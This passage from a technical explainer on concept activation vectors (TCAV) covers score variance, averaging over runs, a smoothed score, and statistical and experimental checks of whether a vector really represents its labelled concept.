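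They present this as an intuition, and it probably explains only part of the plateau. A sensitivity of exactly zero should be rare, and a picture with any other value stops changing sign once $N$ is large enough. The fits also suggest that the vectors themselves contribute. In ResNet-50's layer2, the floor in the variance of the TCAV score was 0.00307 with the hinge loss, 0.00134 with logistic regression and 0.00033 with the difference of means. In one layer of a text classifier, the floors were 0.037, 0.023 and practically zero, respectively. The estimators whose vectors still varied most at large $N$ also had the most variable scores. If borderline pictures explained the whole plateau, the difference of means should have levelled off too.

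The level at which the variance plateaus also matters. A variance of 0.00134 is a standard deviation of 0.037, which hardly affects the conclusion from a score of 0.9. The text classifier's variance of 0.023 is a standard deviation of 0.15, which is enough to make a score of 0.6 meaningless.

### Splitting a budget between images and runs

Averaging the TCAV score over several runs reduces its variance even when larger random sets don't. If $s$ runs give independent scores $T_1, \dots, T_s$, each with variance $\sigma_T^2$, then

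$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} T_j\right) = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{j=1}^{s} \mathrm{Var}(T_j) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{s} .$$

Now suppose that the user has $R$ random images in total and splits them evenly, so that each run gets $N = R/s$. If the variance of one run's score is $a/N + b$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a s}{R} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s} .$$

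Splitting the random images among $s$ runs and averaging the scores leaves the first term of the variance unchanged and divides the floor by $s$, so it helps only when the score has a floor. For logistic regression in layer2, the fitted variance of the score is $0.0396/N + 0.00134$. With 2,000 random images, this fit predicts a standard deviation of 0.037 for a single run and 0.009 for the average of 20 runs with 100 images each. The single-run figure extrapolates well beyond the sizes in the experiment.

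Wenkmann and Garreau ran this comparison with 2,000 random images and found that the variance of the average score did fall as the number of runs increased. The cost is computing time, which grew by a factor of about 1.5 each time they doubled the number of runs. They recommend two different strategies:

- For a stable direction, as in steering a model or removing a spurious feature, use the difference of means and put as many random images as possible into each run.
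- For a stable TCAV score, use several runs with a modest number of random images each and average the scores.

They give no universal numbers and advise users to recalibrate when they change the network, layer or software.

With the difference of means, a user can combine the benefits of a large random set and repeated runs. The average of 20 vectors, each built from 100 random images, is identical to the vector built from all 2,000, provided that she averages before rescaling to length one. She can therefore do 20 runs, average the vectors to get the direction, and average the scores. She can also use the runs to estimate the variance, and their scores to test for significance.

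### When there are few concept images

The theorem treats the concept images as fixed, so its variance comes only from the random images. *α-TCAV* treats both sets as random draws, so for the difference of means the total variance is $\sigma_C^2/M + \sigma_R^2/N$, the formula from the section on concept images. As $N$ grows, the second term approaches zero and $\sigma_C^2/M$ remains. Unlike the fitted floors, this floor is real, and only more concept images can lower it.

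If both kinds of image vary equally, the random images contribute half of the total variance when the two sets are the same size and 9% when the random set is ten times as large. With 50 concept images, using many more than a few hundred random ones therefore has little benefit.

The spread between repeated runs doesn't reflect this floor because every run uses the same concept images. With $M = N = 50$, equal variances $\sigma^2$ and 20 runs, the variance of the average vector estimated from that spread is $\sigma^2/1000$. Its actual variance, over draws of both image sets, is $\sigma^2/50 + \sigma^2/1000$, which is 21 times as large. Resampling the concept images with replacement for every run gives a spread that also includes variation from the choice of concept images.

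### A smoother score

*α-TCAV* also proposes a different score. The usual one gives every picture a full vote, even if its sensitivity is tiny compared with its own uncertainty. The new score replaces the jump at zero with a smooth curve:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\, \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of pictures in the class, $S_i$ is the sensitivity of picture $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of $S_i$ over new draws of the concept and random images. The constant $\kappa$ sets how steep the curve is, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau_i = 0.1$, a sensitivity of 0.3 counts as 0.999 and one of 0.03 counts as 0.62.

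For the difference of means, one run is enough to estimate $\tau_i$. The user takes the dot product of the picture's gradient with the activations of every concept image and every random image. If these two lists of numbers have variances $s_C^2$ and $s_R^2$, then

$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{s_C^2}{M} + \frac{s_R^2}{N} .$$

The ratio $S_i/\tau_i$ is then the test statistic for comparing the two lists with Welch's t-test, a standard test for whether two groups have different means.

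*α-TCAV* singles out two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each picture contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior information about its size. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the average over $s$ runs that split the same images, and its variance is never larger. For a picture with a true sensitivity of zero, the variance is about a third lower. This score equals the expected result of the split runs given the pooled vector, so it excludes the noise from splitting. These guarantees assume normally distributed vectors with a known covariance matrix.

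The smooth score reduces the borderline problem but doesn't remove it. With $\kappa = 1$, the contribution of a picture whose true sensitivity is zero is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however many images the user collects. Its variance is therefore 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the ordinary vote.

The stronger point in *α-TCAV* is that splitting the random images into small sets gives noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5. The table applies the normal model above to a single picture and 2,000 random images. It shows the average share of runs in which the sensitivity is positive, with the standard deviation in brackets.

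| True sensitivity | One run with 2,000 | 20 runs with 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 0$ | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.11) |
| $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$ | 1.00 (0.002) | 0.84 (0.08) |

Splitting the images into runs helps a great deal when the true sensitivity is zero, but it makes the result less accurate and less stable when the sensitivity is clearly positive. Wenkmann and Garreau compare only variances, so this bias doesn't show up in their results. *α-TCAV* therefore recommends using all the images for one vector and applying the smooth score to it. Splitting is still reasonable for users who have to report ordinary TCAV scores, but they should report $N$ with the score, since a smaller $N$ alone can lower it from 1.00 to 0.84.

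A test of the smooth score used photographs of birds, a ResNet-18 with a new classifier on top, ten attributes and ten bird classes. The images were redrawn 250 times for totals of 40, 160 and 400 images, and the smooth score was compared with the ordinary single-run score and an average over five runs. The smooth score with $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ varied least, and the ordinary score varied most. The variance of all the scores fell as the number of images grew, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts.

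The results did depend on how the researchers defined the concept's direction. They computed one reference vector from all birds with and without an attribute, and another by comparing birds within each species and averaging over species. The share of pictures with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two, because the first vector partly reflects which species have the attribute. As the number of images grew and the noise fell, the error of some smooth scores relative to the species-balanced reference rose slightly, because the vector was converging on the wrong direction.

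## How can one tell whether the vector represents the concept?

A CAV can be stable from run to run and still not represent the concept in its label. Any two sets of images yield a vector, even, as Kim and colleagues point out, sets chosen at random. Users normally check the classifier's accuracy and test the TCAV score for statistical significance. These checks catch some vectors that are pure noise, but a "striped" vector that mostly represents close-ups could pass both. To find out what a vector represents, the user has to look at the images that score highest on it and, where possible, add the concept to images or remove it.

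### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Suppose that a layer outputs $d$ numbers and the user has $d+1$ training images in general position, meaning that no hyperplane passes through all of their activation vectors. A linear classifier can then separate them under any labelling. To see why, look for weights that give every image its own label as its score:

$$w \cdot a_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, d+1 .$$

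Requiring the classifier to score every concept image $+1$ and every random image $-1$ gives $d+1$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the intercept. Because the images' activations are in general position, these equations have exactly one solution. The resulting classifier therefore has 100% training accuracy, whichever images the user put in which set.

In a plane, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail, as it did for the tigers, zebras, lions and cows in the section on classifiers. Splitting the 161 training images of the Captum tutorial into any two groups takes only 160 dimensions, and a flattened layer can have 100,352.

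A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 applies to layers with fewer dimensions. For $n$ images in general position in a $d$-dimensional layer, the share of all possible labellings that a hyperplane can separate equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With 161 images in a 64-dimensional layer, the share is only 0.7%, so a perfect fit there would be evidence of a real difference between the concept images and the random ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite the theorem to explain why linear classifiers did worse on held-out images in deeper, smaller layers. That explanation is incomplete, because the theorem only describes how easily a classifier fits its training images.

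### What held-out accuracy shows

A classifier trained to separate two random sets of images from the same pool should get about 50% of held-out images right, because random labels carry no information about new images. Accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the two sets differ systematically.

Small test sets often can't establish even that a classifier does better than chance. Guessing gets at least 14 of 20 images right 5.8% of the time and at least 15 right 2.1% of the time, so a difference of one image can determine whether the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Even 15 of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 51% to 91%. With 20 concept images and 20 random ones, Captum's split leaves 13 for testing, and the classifier has to get at least 10 of them right to pass the same threshold.

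In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) investigated which training images teach a network a concept. They removed up to 10,000 of the most influential images, retrained their ResNet-18 networks and found that the accuracy of the concept classifiers didn't change. But for one of their two concepts, a transition from fine to coarse detail within a picture, they had only 20 validation images, so accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points. They note that this is why the accuracies for a given network were identical. The result for the other concept, snakes, is more convincing because it rests on 170 images.

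A permutation test measures how accurate the classifier would be by chance, instead of assuming that it would guess like a coin flip. The user shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier, records its held-out accuracy, and repeats this many times. If 9 of 999 classifiers trained on shuffled labels do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is $(9+1)/(999+1) = 0.01$. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran such a test, and all their concept classifiers were significant at 0.05 except some in two layers of the network for bird species. They tested 112 bird concepts, so about six would pass in any layer by chance even if the layer encoded none of them.

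Even a classifier with significant accuracy may not work well on images from another collection. Konz and colleagues first tried concepts from Broden and found that the classifiers did not generalise well to arbitrary ImageNet pictures. Testing on held-out Broden pictures might not have revealed this. A few dozen striped and unstriped photographs from a different source make a better test than a larger number from the same source as the training images.

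A classifier can tell red pictures from others using the raw pixels, so being able to separate concept images from random ones at a certain layer doesn't show that the network has learned the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition is therefore too generous, since it counts a concept as learned by a layer if the two sets of images can be separated there. Training the same classifier on the pixels, or on activations from a copy of the network with random weights, shows how much of the accuracy the network's training has added.

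### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models have argued for years about what a probe's accuracy means. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. To measure the skill, they train the probe on a control task with random labels and subtract:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task} .$$

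Linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective. This supports using linear classifiers for CAVs. Anyone who uses a more flexible classifier instead, such as a kernel SVM, has more reason to run a control.

Control tasks need some adapting for images. In a typical control task for language, every distinct word gets a random part of speech, and the probe can memorise these labels because the same words recur in the test sentences. Individual photographs don't recur, so if each one gets its own random label, control accuracy is 50% and selectivity gives no information beyond held-out accuracy.

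The user therefore needs groups that recur, such as ImageNet classes. Konz and colleagues built their snake concept from ImageNet's 17 snake classes. A suitable control would be 17 unrelated classes, such as teapots and tractors. If a classifier can detect that arbitrary collection almost as well as another detects snakes, high accuracy on snakes mainly shows that the network distinguishes the classes it was trained on.

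*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what control tasks measure. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 percentage points less than on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the paper, although another of the paper's experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a network's activations can't contain information about random labels. The objection is fair, because activations that identify the word contain all that a probe needs to look up the word's random label. Likewise, high accuracy on 17 arbitrary classes may be due to the layer rather than the classifier, so low selectivity doesn't prove that a vector is bad.

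A more recent design uses a control to test one specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written-out reasoning will help when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only thing that can predict them. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

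A CAV might reflect which collection an image comes from rather than whether it shows stripes. To check this, the user can shuffle the labels "striped" and "not striped" within each collection and retrain the classifier. If the retrained classifier is still 80% accurate on the shuffled labels of held-out images, the collection alone is enough to predict most of the labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. For CAVs, this holds only if nothing besides the concept separates the concept images from the random images. If all the striped images are close-ups, the classifier can use that difference to identify them, but it wouldn't help with a random grouping of classes. Selectivity would then be high even though it would be wrong to label the vector "striped".

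### The significance test

To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with new random images. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the TCAV scores. If the scores have mean $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s_T$ over $n$ runs, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T / \sqrt{n}} .$$

They treat the concept as related to the class if the test can rule out an average of 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the significance threshold, for example from 0.05 to 0.025.

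The test clearly worked in one case. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the CAVs in that layer failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture. However, everyone knew the right answer beforehand, and one such case is weak evidence of how often the test is wrong.

A significant result can reflect a negligible effect. With a mean score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs give $t = 0.02 / (0.1/\sqrt{500}) \approx 4.5$ and a p-value of about 0.00001. With 30 runs, the same mean and standard deviation give $t \approx 1.1$, which is far from significant. The user chooses the number of runs, so she can make almost any departure from 0.5 significant. She should report the mean score along with the p-value.

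Correcting for two hypotheses is also not enough for most studies. Testing three textures in nine layers, for example, involves 27 tests. At the corrected threshold of 0.025, the chance of at least one false positive is about 50% if the tests are independent.

The most serious flaw is that all the runs share the same concept images. Suppose someone treats 50 random images as a concept and contrasts them with 500 other random sets of 50, using the difference of means. By chance, the average activation of the concept images differs somewhat from the population's average. Let $z$ be this offset along the gradient of the class score, in standard errors. In each run, the random set adds an error of the same typical size, so the sensitivity is positive with probability $\Phi(z)$.

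At the last convolutional layer, where each run scores 0 or 1, the average score is close to $\Phi(z)$. Across different choices of the fixed set, $\Phi(z)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs and a threshold of 0.025, the result is significant whenever the average differs from 0.5 by more than 0.05, so about 90% of these meaningless "concepts" pass the test. The share will differ in other layers, but the cause is the same.

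Nicolson and colleagues use 30 runs and also train random CAVs on pairs of random sets. They compare the two groups of scores using Welch's t-test with a threshold of 0.01. The random CAVs provide a measured baseline, but it is usually close to 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. Their test is stricter, mostly because it uses fewer runs and a lower threshold. But it still compares averages, and the concept images are the same in every run. In the example above, nearly 40% of the meaningless concepts would pass if the comparison used 30 independent random CAVs.

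A better baseline treats sets of random images as if they were concepts. The user draws 99 such sets, each as large as the concept set, and does a full series of runs for each. If the average score for "striped" is further from 0.5 than the average score for every random set, the p-value is 0.01. With 30 runs per set, the baseline requires 2,970 vectors, which would take about 15 minutes to compute for a late layer of ResNet-50 at the speed reported for FastCAV.

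Failing the test doesn't show that the vector is bad either. Even a perfect "striped" vector should fail for a class whose score doesn't depend on stripes. The result depends on both the vector and how the network uses it, so you can't tell from a failure alone which one caused it.

### Looking at what scores high

Kim and colleagues validate their vectors by sorting pictures they did not use in training. They rank the pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and the vector. For the "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked first.

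That example worked because every picture in the pool showed stripes, so the ranking had to reflect something else. A user can run a similar test by sorting pictures *without* stripes along her "striped" vector. If close-ups of bark and fabric come first, the vector partly represents close-ups. Sorting a mixed pool is less revealing, because striped pictures will rank highest whether or not the vector also represents something else.

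Cosine similarity and projection can rank pictures differently. With the CAV $(0.894, 0.447)$ from the hand example, a picture with activations $(2, 1)$ has a cosine similarity of 1.0 and a projection of 2.2. A picture with activations $(6, 0)$ has a lower similarity, 0.89, but a higher projection, 5.4. The classifier's score depends on the projection, so ranking by projection is better for finding out what the classifier detects.

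People also tend to see what they expect. Someone who knows that the vector is called "striped" will find stripes in the top ten pictures. It is safer to show them to a colleague who doesn't know the label and ask what they have in common.

Another check is to generate an image that activates the CAV as strongly as possible, by starting from a random image and letting an optimiser adjust its pixels. Kim and colleagues call this "empirical deep dream" and show the resulting patterns for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies. They consider the patterns recognisable, but they judged them by eye, knowing the labels. The technique also produces patterns for random directions, so it helps to generate some for random CAVs and test whether other people can tell them apart from the concept's patterns. A pattern may also show only part of what the vector represents. For example, if striped fur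 activates the CAV most, grass may not appear in the image even though it contributes to the vector.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAV with those of related concepts, which takes almost no extra work. The comparison is most useful if the user writes down beforehand which pairs should be similar and which opposed. Nicolson and colleagues used it to spot a problem with the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" vascular structures, whose TCAV scores had looked sensible.

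If the user suspects that the vector represents some particular thing other than the concept, she can test for it. Konz and colleagues worried that their classifiers for transitions between fine and coarse detail had merely learned to detect boundaries, so they trained new classifiers to distinguish images of such transitions from images of boundaries. The new classifiers were about 75–90% accurate, depending on the layer, and they concluded that the original classifiers could tell transitions from boundaries.

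That doesn't follow. The new classifier shows that the layer contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of image, but the original vector might still ignore it. The accuracy is also based on only 20 validation images again. A direct test would project both kinds of image onto the original vector. If boundaries score as high as transitions, the vector detects boundaries.

### Tests with a known answer

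Checks by eye are more trustworthy if the method has worked in cases where the answer was known. Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, described in the introduction, was an early attempt to create such a case. In the cleanest dataset, the caption always matched the picture. In another, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. The more often the caption is wrong, the more a network has to rely on the image.

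Each class had two CAVs, one built from its pictures and the other from captions on images whose other pixels had been shuffled. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions served as an approximate measure of how much it relied on the image rather than the caption. For cabs, the image mattered more than the caption in all four networks, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept.

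The agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy. A vector built from pictures of cabs will almost certainly represent something relevant to the class "cab", whereas a vector for "striped" can go wrong in all the ways described earlier. The ground truth is also approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether the network can classify from the image alone, but a network that uses both image and caption could do well without captions and still be sensitive to them.

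In the same paper, a doctor reviewed results for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. One kind of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for level 1, although it is typical of level 2. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with the network's tendency to grade level 1 as level 2. But if the aneurysms raise the score for level 1, they should make the network more likely to grade pictures as level 1, which is the opposite error, unless they raise the score for level 2 even more. Because the network's tendency would fit several different TCAV results, it only weakly confirms this one.

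Elements, the dataset of coloured shapes, allows a more reliable check. It has a class for every combination of two or three concepts, and Nicolson and colleagues argue that a network can only be accurate on all of them if it uses the concepts correctly. Their network was 99.98% accurate on validation images, which made it possible to recognise the contradictions between layers and the high score for "red" as probable faults of the method.

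These experiments mostly test the TCAV score. Pahde and colleagues test the vector itself with pairs of images, one with a timestamp and one without. The difference in activations between the two images shows the concept's actual direction. Anyone who can edit their images can run the same test on their own network. Twenty photographs of plain shirts and twenty copies with stripes painted on are enough to start.

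### Encoded or used?

*α-TCAV* separates two easily confused questions: whether the network encodes the concept, and whether it uses the concept for its prediction. The classifier's accuracy is supposed to test the first, and the sensitivities test the second. The distinction is right, but both tests depend on the vector. The sensitivity shows how the class score responds to *stripes* only if stripes move the activations along the CAV.

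Edited images can test this last step. Let $a$ be the activations of a picture, $a'$ those of the same picture with stripes added, and $S$ the conceptual sensitivity. If the CAV captures the relevant change, the class score should change by roughly

$$S \times \left( v \cdot (a' - a) \right) .$$

In the brightness example from the section on classifiers, the classifier's CAV gave a sensitivity of $-0.71$ although stripes had no effect on the class score. Adding stripes moves the activations by 0.71 along that CAV, so the predicted change in the score is $-0.71 \times 0.71 = -0.5$, while the actual change is zero. Because the classifier is 100% accurate, the error shows up only when one changes the image and measures the class score.

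The predicted and actual changes needn't be close in size, because the prediction uses a gradient, which describes only tiny steps. But if their signs differ for many pictures, the user shouldn't trust the TCAV score. The skin-lesion researchers in the introduction ran a simple version of this test when they drew ink on pictures of skin and watched the model's output.

If editing the pictures is impractical, the user can change the activations instead. She sets each picture's component along the CAV to the average for random images, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the class score changes. She then does the same with several random CAVs. If removing the "striped" component lowers the zebra score far more than removing the component along a random CAV, the network uses whatever the "striped" vector represents. The vector may partly represent grass, so the user still needs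 the other checks on its meaning.

If the zebra score hardly changes, she should train a new classifier on the altered activations before concluding that the network ignores stripes. If the new classifier still detects stripes in 90% of held-out pictures, the layer also encodes them in other directions, and the network may be using those.
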